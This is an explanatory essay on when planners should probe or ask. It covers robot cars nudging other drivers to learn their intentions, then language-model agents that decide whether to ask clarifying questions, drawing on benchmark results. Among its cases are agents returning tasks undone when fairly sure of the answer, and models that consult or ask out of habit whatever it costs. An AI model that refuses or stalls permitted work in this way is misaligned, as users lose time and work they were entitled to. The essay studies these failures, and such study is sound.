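The gap between the implicit planner and the tree without learning is statistically significant, but the gap between the implicit and explicit planners is not (p = 0.123). Hu and colleagues expected a smaller advantage here because a recorded driver cannot respond to the car. Probing can still help, since a lack of reaction is evidence that the driver will not make room.

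A test with one-tenth-scale cars produced something close to turn-off. The other car was programmed to make way, with some probability, once the planner's car came near enough. In a representative trial, the cautious planner held back and never finished overtaking. The certainty-equivalent planner made an unnecessary lane change because its best guess lagged behind what the other car was doing. The probing planner overtook cleanly. Each planner had only five trials, and both cars were robots. Hu and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work.

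### A reaction is not permission

In the off-switch game, the human could refuse a proposal without losing anything, but a driver who refuses to brake for a robot car edging into the lane risks a crash. Braking therefore shows that the driver has noticed the car and wants to avoid a collision, but not that the driver agrees to the merge. The car learns what the driver will do under pressure, which is all it needs to plan.

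The car still defers to some extent, because it gives way when the driver does not react. In Sadigh and colleagues' study, the car backed off for people playing with a phone, since it could not rely on them to brake. This is sensible for safety, but it rewards distracted drivers by making attentive ones give way instead.

The car may also partly cause the driver's reaction. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), probing influences the driver's intention to yield as well as revealing it. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues show that a car can use the same kind of model to get a person to change lanes or go first at an intersection. A driver who yields after several probes may have been willing from the start or may have given in to the probing.

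The robot in the off-switch game also shared the human's objective, so any harm from an experiment counted as a cost to the robot. The car serves its passengers, and the driver it tests is a bystander. Hu and Fisac say that their planner optimises the robot's own performance, though designers could adapt it to be altruistic. The condition "only as far as it lowers expected cost" therefore limits probing only by the costs the designer has included.

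In the merging example, suppose the car nudges once, nudges again if the driver brakes, and merges if the driver brakes both times. It gives up the first time the driver doesn't brake. If the reactions are independent and each nudge is a loss of 0.1 to the car, the policy is worth about 0.2 to the car. If each nudge also startles or delays the other driver, at a loss of 0.2, the total for both is about −0.1, but a car that counts only its own losses will still follow the policy.

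One objection to such experiments is that they put people at risk without their consent. The volunteers in the simulator agreed to take part, but a driver on a public road has not, and may never know that the other car was testing them. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed. They also say that people may react badly, that a defensive driver might become more aggressive, and that safe exploration is crucial.

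One reply is that people already drive this way. Sadigh and colleagues open with the example of a human driver who nudges towards a lane to see whether someone will let them in. Refusing to probe is also dangerous, as the crashes of the non-probing planners suggest, and a car that waits for certainty may never move in dense traffic. These reasons justify some probing, but a manufacturer that installs one planner in thousands of cars makes a choice that no individual driver makes about how much risk other people face.

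### Limits on the experiment

A shield limits the physical danger, but it intervenes only when a collision is close, so it permits probes that are frightening or merely rude. Its guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the other vehicle can move.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, limit the probing itself. If p is the variance of the car's belief about the driver, they define the remaining ambiguity as

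ρ = p / (1 + p)

and penalise the car for ambiguity in its plan, with weight λ. This is a form of explicit probing, but the incentive can never exceed λρ. They prove that information-seeking raises the planned cost by at most λρ, plus any error from solving the optimisation imperfectly. With λ = 1, the car can sacrifice up to 0.5 when the variance is 1, but only 0.09 when the variance has fallen to 0.1. Probing therefore fades as the car learns, without a fixed stopping rule.

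The same uncertainty widens the safety margin. The planner requires the average margin in the worst few per cent of cases to exceed a fixed minimum plus a multiple of p, so the car has most reason to probe when it must also leave the most room. Over 5,000 simulations, the method succeeded in 94.6% of lane merges and 93.2% of intersection crossings, the best results among the planners tested. Collisions still occurred in 1.2% of merges and 1.4% of crossings, since the planner can break the margin requirement at a penalty. The bound on probing assumes that the driver's character stays fixed, so it fails if probing makes the driver more timid or more aggressive. It also covers only the car's costs, not the driver's.

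*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each experiment before running it. The system generates pairs of plans, an informative one and a backup that continues the task without exploring. It discards any pair in which either plan fails a safety check, then any whose informative plan would exceed a total budget for exploration. From the remaining pairs, it picks the informative plan expected to teach it the most for the time it takes. If no pairs remain, it follows a backup or continues with its previous plan.

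In a simulated race with unknown tyre grip, this system spent 10.5 seconds on informative driving, while planners given a bonus for gathering information spent 71 to 76 seconds. It also had the fastest lap, at 76.4 seconds. A planner that never learned took 244.9 seconds, but one that learned only from ordinary driving took 77.1, so deliberate experiments saved just 0.7 seconds. When ordinary driving provides much of the information, it may be best to do almost no probing.

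The plans in the race also depended on the permitted risk. In a test on a slippery track, the plan chosen with a 1% failure tolerance stayed within the tyres' limits, while those chosen with tolerances of 5% and 10% exceeded them. The tolerance applies to each planning decision separately, so a car that made 20 independent probes, each with a 5% chance of failure, would have a 64% chance of at least one failure.

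Naveed and colleagues study drag and friction. A designer could use the same checks for probes of human drivers, but would have to specify the range of human reactions to check against. Unlike tyre grip, a driver's behaviour may change because a car is testing it. The budget would also have to include the other driver's losses. Otherwise, the system could certify an experiment as low-loss because someone else bears the loss.

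### Asking another driver

A car can ask its own driver directly. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes vehicles that can clarify a request, explain a manoeuvre or prepare the driver to take control, then adapt to the response. Feng notes that these interactions also shape the behaviour the vehicle observes, so asking is not a perfectly neutral measurement either.

An indicator light is the closest thing cars have to a question. When a car signals and stays in its lane until someone makes room, other drivers can refuse by driving on, without consequence. A car that nudges its way in makes the same request, but makes the driver being asked responsible for avoiding a crash.

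The indicator is often less informative than a nudge, so a probing car may not use it. Suppose that in the merging example an attentive driver makes room for a signalling car 60% of the time, and a distracted driver happens to slow down 3% of the time. Signalling and then merging if a gap opens is worth 0.15. If the planner counts only the car's own losses, nudging is worth about 0.2 and is the better choice. If it also counts the other driver's losses, nudging is worth about −0.1 and signalling is better. The car is equally uncertain in both cases and gives learning the same weight, so whether it asks by signalling or experiments by nudging depends on whose losses its designer has it count.

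## Language-model agents that can ask before acting

Language-model agents for coding, planning and customer service can stop to ask a person a question, which a robot car has few ways to do with another driver. Researchers have started to measure when these agents ask. The comparisons below with the three controllers are an interpretation of that evidence, and worked numbers without a named source are illustrations.

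### Sixty minutes against five

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a date filter to a sales report. The agent assigns a 70% probability to "date" meaning the order date and 30% to it meaning the delivery date. A wrong guess will waste 60 minutes, and a question will take 5 minutes of the programmer's time. Guessing wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so asking is better. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, guessing wastes only 3 minutes on average, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

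The break-even probability is 1 − 5/60, or about 92%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the general rule that an agent with accurate beliefs should consult a human whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/w, where c is the loss from consulting and w the loss from a mistake. People seem to face the same trade-off in conversation, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models their choice between acting and asking with expected regret, which in this example is the 18 minutes.

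A certainty-equivalent agent assumes the programmer meant the more likely reading. It expects to lose nothing by guessing, so it guesses at both 70% and 95% confidence. A cautious agent counts the 18 minutes it expects to lose by guessing at 70%, but not the use it could make of an answer, so it treats a question as 5 wasted minutes. If returning the task undone loses the programmer 10 minutes, the cautious agent returns it at 70% and guesses at 95%. An actively probing agent asks at 70% and guesses at 95%.

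The probing agent also takes into account how long a question would take and how long a mistake would take to fix. If the programmer is in a meeting and a question would take 20 minutes, the agent doesn't ask when it is 70% sure of its guess. If a wrong guess would delete records that take 600 minutes to restore, guessing when 95% sure loses 30 minutes on average, so it asks. It should therefore ask more often when a request is really ambiguous, less often when asking takes longer, and more often when mistakes are harder to undo. An agent that always asked when a request looked vague would show only the first of these patterns.

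### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 real software problems that human reviewers had judged well specified. GPT-4o rewrote each as a short summary without details such as error messages and code. Agents then worked from the full description, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who knew the full description.

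When the instructions forced the agents to consult the user, all six models solved significantly more problems than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose to 89% of its rate with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose to 54% of its own.

In a second experiment, the agent chose whether to ask. The neutral prompt said that it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate prompt told it to check that it had everything it needed, and the strong prompt said that asking was critical to success. Each cell shows the share of complete problems on which the agent asked, then the share of incomplete ones.

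| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8%; 56% | 10%; 58% | 3%; 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0%; 19% | 24%; 91% | 36%; 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0%; 3% | 2%; 10% | 6%; 34% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30%; 69% | 8%; 17% | 4%; 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46%; 43% | 95%; 91% | 93%; 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 asked far more often about incomplete problems than complete ones under every prompt, as a probing agent would. Llama asked about both at similar rates, Qwen never asked, and Deepseek asked less often when prompted to ask more. The prompts didn't change what was missing, but telling an agent that questions are critical gives it some reason to value them more. A probing agent might therefore ask more under the strong prompt, but mainly about incomplete problems. Llama's rate of asking about complete problems rose from 46% to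 93%, which looks more like following an instruction than probing.

The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would have counted as not asking. The summaries were also vaguer than most real requests, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on gaps that appear only as the work proceeds. Its 300 tasks involve SQL database queries or software repairs, and each has three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. For example, a query might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only if a question targets one of the gaps. Each cell in the table gives the figure for SQL, then for software, and a task counts as solved if any of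 three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86%; 67% | 5%; 2% | 14%; 24% | 55%; 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86%; 67% | 17%; 1% | 23%; 27% | 54%; 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89%; 85% | 35%; 5% | 59%; 36% | 36%; 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91%; 69% | 39%; 9% | 61%; 35% | 54%; 26% |

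The fall in solved tasks exaggerates how badly the agents asked, because an agent can solve a task only by resolving every gap. An agent that independently found each of four gaps with probability 0.6 would find all four in 13% of attempts. The share of gaps resolved is a better measure, but it is still low. On the software tasks, every model missed more than 60% of the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the SQL gaps when it could inspect the database but only 11% when it had just the task description, so asking well depends partly on exploring the environment. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study, the Claude Sonnet models also explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there, while Deepseek and Qwen asked at once, partly about details they could have found in the code. A probing agent would look first whenever looking takes less effort than asking and answers the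 question equally well.

### Questions whose answers change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 43 planning tasks that test whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. In one task, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but neither deadline is in the records. Only the first deadline changes the best schedule, though both sound equally important.

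A solver measures how much each fact matters by finding the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, given that the fact may or may not hold. If the same plan is best either way, the fact has no value to the planner. A fact can therefore affect the result without affecting which plan is best. In a task about blending sweets, the true prices of glucose syrup and maltose both reduce profit, but only the maltose price changes the best blend.

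Four models planned with all the facts and then with only what they could learn by asking. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best first plans. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a plan that can't be carried out, its average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. The other three models learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. On the 17 large tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan, these three showed no clear preference for the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions on these tasks than on the smaller ones, 11.2 per task, but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

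This is weaker evidence against probing than it looks, because an agent must decide whether to ask before it knows the answer. Vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40 doesn't change the schedule, but a deadline of 9:00 might have, so a perfect prober could reasonably ask about both vehicles. The operator also refuses to answer open questions such as "any other constraints?", which a sensible human assistant might ask first. Even so, an agent that reasoned about its own plan should ask first about deadlines that the plan only just meets, and so should find relevant facts more often than the agents did in the large tasks.

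The agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which averaged only 0.6 questions per task, reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. It deferred mainly by accepting correction rather than by asking. In a related study, the 19 people who played the operator often gave less help than a simulated one. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulator to match the human replies, but benchmarks that don't may overstate how easy it is to get information from people.

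*CONTRA* (2026) gives a coding agent a way to test whether a question is relevant. The agent generates programs under different possible answers to the question and checks whether they behave differently. In the sales report example, if filtering by order date and by delivery date always gave the same rows, the question would be pointless. On a benchmark of coding requests, agents built on four models chose questions more accurately with this method than with the alternatives. Among the alternatives, agents that relied on the model's own judgement often missed necessary questions, while an older method that asked whenever sampled programs disagreed asked many unnecessary ones.

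An answer also loses value as work proceeds. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this on long tasks. Clarifying the goal early gave a 78% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but doing so after the first 10% of the work had almost no value. Clarifying the inputs remained useful until about halfway. Asking for any clarification after the midpoint gave worse results than never asking, so an agent that asks only once it is stuck will often ask too late. Likewise, knowing the valve's gain was worth more when more moves remained.

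### When questions become expensive

Researchers have to vary the penalty for asking to see whether agents weigh it. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer by itself or consult an expert with a stated accuracy of 60%, 80% or 95%. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but consulting the expert carried a stated penalty. With an 80% accurate expert and a penalty of 0.1 points, consulting earns 0.7 points on average, so a model should consult only if it is less than 70% confident in its own answer. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately and adjusted it to match the model's actual accuracy.

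All seven models in the main experiment consulted more often when they were less confident, but they hardly responded to the expert's accuracy. Raising it from 60% to 95% should have increased consulting by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from −4 to +6. Raising the charge for consulting from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced consulting by 10 to 16 points, but in four of the models consulting rose by 12 to 14.

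With the largest deduction for consulting the expert, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5, while a model's own wrong answer scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions. A model trying to score points would have no reason to do this, whatever it believed about the expert or its own ability.

In separate tests, the models correctly picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to combine accuracy with the charge for consulting to choose the better action, they were right only 59–69% of the time, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. Supplying the two expected scores raised this to 83–99.7%. The seven models were fairly small and ran without step-by-step reasoning. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, 28 clearly still consulted on more than 5% of questions at the largest charge,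 and 16 on more than half. The test measures whether a model seeks help with facts, so it bears only indirectly on whether an agent will ask what a user wants.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning makes a large difference. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, then either acted on each one or escalated it to a human. To help them judge their chance of being right, the models were given the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. Every model escalated less as this accuracy rose, but the level at which they began to act on most predictions varied widely. GPT-5-mini acted on more than half once accuracy passed about 53%, just above chance. GPT-5-nano needed 91%, and Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated most cases even at 100%, according to the fitted line.

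Two models were then told that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, so they should act only when their chance of being right was above 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

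Qwen almost never used the costs unless it could reason about them. GPT-5-mini used them somewhat even at its lowest reasoning setting, and did best when it had both the costs and more reasoning. This is some of the clearest evidence of agents weighing costs as a probing controller would. But the experiment gave agents only the ratio between the costs of questions and mistakes, so it can't show which of the two they responded to. The mistakes were wrong predictions, and none did irreversible damage.

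Robot models did poorly on a similar test. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), the stated penalty for asking a question ranged from 1 to 10. The best policy was to ask when the penalty was below about 5.3 and otherwise act without asking. No model followed this policy, and one built on Qwen asked in every episode, whatever the penalty.

### Too many questions

Agents can also ask too much. *LHAW* (2026) distinguishes repeated questions, questions about information already in the request, and sets of questions that improve the result too little for their number. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score whole conversations with a reward for finding the user's meaning, minus the length of the agent's messages and penalties for ineffective questions. They found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in when they stopped asking.

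*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured the burden on users in 382 customer-service tasks, with simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question adds 1 point to the burden score for the interruption, up to 1 more for being hard to read, and up to 1 more for being avoidable. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable because the agent can look it up. When human judges compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their choice of which took more effort matched the scores 75% of the time.

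With no limit on questions, eight models asked an average of 2.84 per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden by 36–73% while keeping 86–94% of the reward, so many of the extra questions added little reward, though some were useful. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of burden as any other model.

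Explicitly calculating the value of information doesn't guarantee better questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it would demand of the user, taking the stakes into account. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to customer service, it burdened users slightly more than unlimited questions did (30.7 against 29.5 on their scale) and earned slightly less reward (47.4 against 49.4). The calculation depends on the model's own estimate of an answer's value, and that estimate may be poor.

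The corresponding failure of abstaining is needless refusal, as when an agent that is 95% sure of the right date filter returns the task undone. Models could answer or consult in the experiment by You and colleagues, and act or escalate in the one by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, so neither experiment could detect excessive abstention, the typical failure of a cautious controller. There is some evidence that models abstain in response to uncertainty. You and colleagues cite work by Kumaran and colleagues showing that signals of confidence inside a model influence whether it abstains, and that models adjust to a confidence threshold stated in their instructions.

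### Rewards for later turns

Training that scores each reply separately doesn't reward useful questions, so some researchers score a reply by how the conversation continues. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) bases preferences on two turns. In question answering, this worked better than standard single-turn labels, and it could teach models to judge when a question was worthwhile.

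*CollabLLM* (2025) evaluates replies over a longer horizon. For each possible reply, a simulator generates possible continuations of the conversation with a user who has a goal g. A function R*(t | g) scores each whole conversation t, and the reply's reward is the average of those scores. Fine-tuning then trains the model to prefer replies that lead to higher-scoring conversations.

In the date-filter example, scoring conversations by the minutes lost would favour asking when 70% of users want the order date and guessing when 95% do. Training of this kind is a form of implicit probing, but its scores have to reflect how much each user gains or loses. If raters only picked the conversation they preferred, the 70% who wanted the order date would choose the guess, which saves them 5 minutes. They would outvote the 30% for whom a question saves 55 minutes, and training would favour guessing.

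The deployed model has learned which replies did best in these simulations, but it doesn't run them itself. If every question in training took 5 minutes of the user's time, training didn't reward the model for learning what to do when a question takes 20.

Other methods reward questions more directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal. This reward resembles dual control's explicit bonus for information, which led Klenske and Hennig's controller to learn things it never used. The method limits the risk of gathering unused information by intervening only when an answer should also improve the agent's later use of tools. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of information affect success on software tasks, then rewards questions accordingly.

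Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on a score that combines the share of gaps resolved with the share of questions on target. According to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, the score rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the model also solved more tasks. A model trained only on SQL also asked better questions about software, so it must have learned something more general than which SQL phrases should prompt a question. However, the training score sets a fixed balance between missed gaps and wasted questions, so it gives the model no reason to ask more when a mistake would be worse.

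You et al. fine-tuned three models, reducing the points they lost through bad decisions about consulting by 59–87%. In a control run with one of the models, they shuffled the stated costs and accuracies so that these no longer matched the correct decisions. Losses still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for the same model with the unshuffled values, so most of its improvement was possible without learning how costs affect the decision. Fine-tuning also made the models less consistent across situations in which consulting had the same expected score.

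DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the comparison of costs before deciding. It then made almost every decision correctly, even for a kind of prediction and a dataset left out of the training. But it had to be given the likely accuracy of its prediction, because the training had not taught it to judge its own uncertainty. Without that information, it made up a figure and decided correctly only about 84% of the time.

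### Agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions with real users, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but the agent's own stops increased faster.

A task's complexity doesn't show how ambiguous it is, so the reasons for stopping are more informative, although Claude itself classified them. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying vague or incomplete requests (13%), asking for passwords or other access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). Only some of these stops depend on uncertainty about what the user wants. An agent without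 a password, for example, has to ask for it whichever controller it resembles. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the results.

Agents' requests for approval might show whether they ask more often when a mistake would be permanent. Testing this would require comparing how often agents ask before irreversible actions and before reversible ones about which they are equally uncertain. A high rate of requests wouldn't be enough, because agents may have learned to request approval for certain types of action whatever the risk. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

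As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to move from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting is to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

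These interruptions show that people are willing to correct the agent but reveal little about how readily it accepts correction. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* notes that a user can stop the agent at any time, and lists this separately from the agent's requests for clarification. By default, the software also requires permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the starting folder. These safeguards don't depend on how uncertain the model is, so a certainty-equivalent model would meet the same permission prompts as a probing one.

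Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. As stated, this rule covers the first of the three patterns but not the other two. It gives the agent no way to weigh an interruption against a mistake. The permission rules take some account of stakes, because changing a file can do more harm than reading one, but they apply equally to a trivial edit and a disastrous one.

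### Asking as a habit

Training could also produce an agent that asks out of habit when a request contains certain cues. Like the robot in the off-switch game that asked before every action, such an agent would match none of the three controllers.

You et al. provide the best evidence for this explanation. When consulting was free, five of the seven models consulted more often, by up to 23 percentage points, if told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, even though this changes nothing about the decision. Describing a charge as a waiting time instead of a fee also changed how often some models consulted. In three models, they copied internal activity from a run with one wording or charge into a run with another. In half of these comparisons, the copied activity reliably shifted the model's decision in the expected direction, so the cues appear to act through identifiable states inside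 the model.

Coding agents show similar signs. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked three questions in a fixed format regardless of the problem, and encouragement had the opposite of its intended effect on Deepseek. Some designers deliberately use a fixed rule. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate the uncertainty of a request from 0 to 1 and ask whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. Such an agent will ask more about ambiguous requests, but the rule doesn't account for the burden of a question or the damage from a mistake.

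Superficial habit alone can't explain when these models ask questions. In the study by You and colleagues, models consulted more when they were less confident, even though the prompt didn't mention their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete problems from incomplete ones fairly well, and the model trained on SQL carried its skill over to software. The model's own uncertainty seems to be part of what triggers a question. Many of these models don't then compare that uncertainty with the costs, but GPT-5-mini's results suggest that reasoning can enable them to do so.

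A habit may also be the stored result of a sensible calculation. If training rewards whole conversations in which a question always takes 5 minutes and a mistake always loses 60, the best policy is to ask whenever the probability of the more likely reading is below 92%. A model that has learned this threshold will behave exactly like a probing agent as long as those times stay the same. You et al. found something similar when they tested models that could consult a larger one. An external rule based only on a model's average accuracy decided when to consult as well as a rule based on its confidence on each question, and both did better than the model's own choices.

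The difference appears when mistakes take longer to repair. If a repair will take 600 minutes, the threshold should rise to about 99%. An agent that keeps the old threshold will still guess when it is 95% sure, which saves the programmer a 5-minute question but adds an average of 30 minutes of repair.
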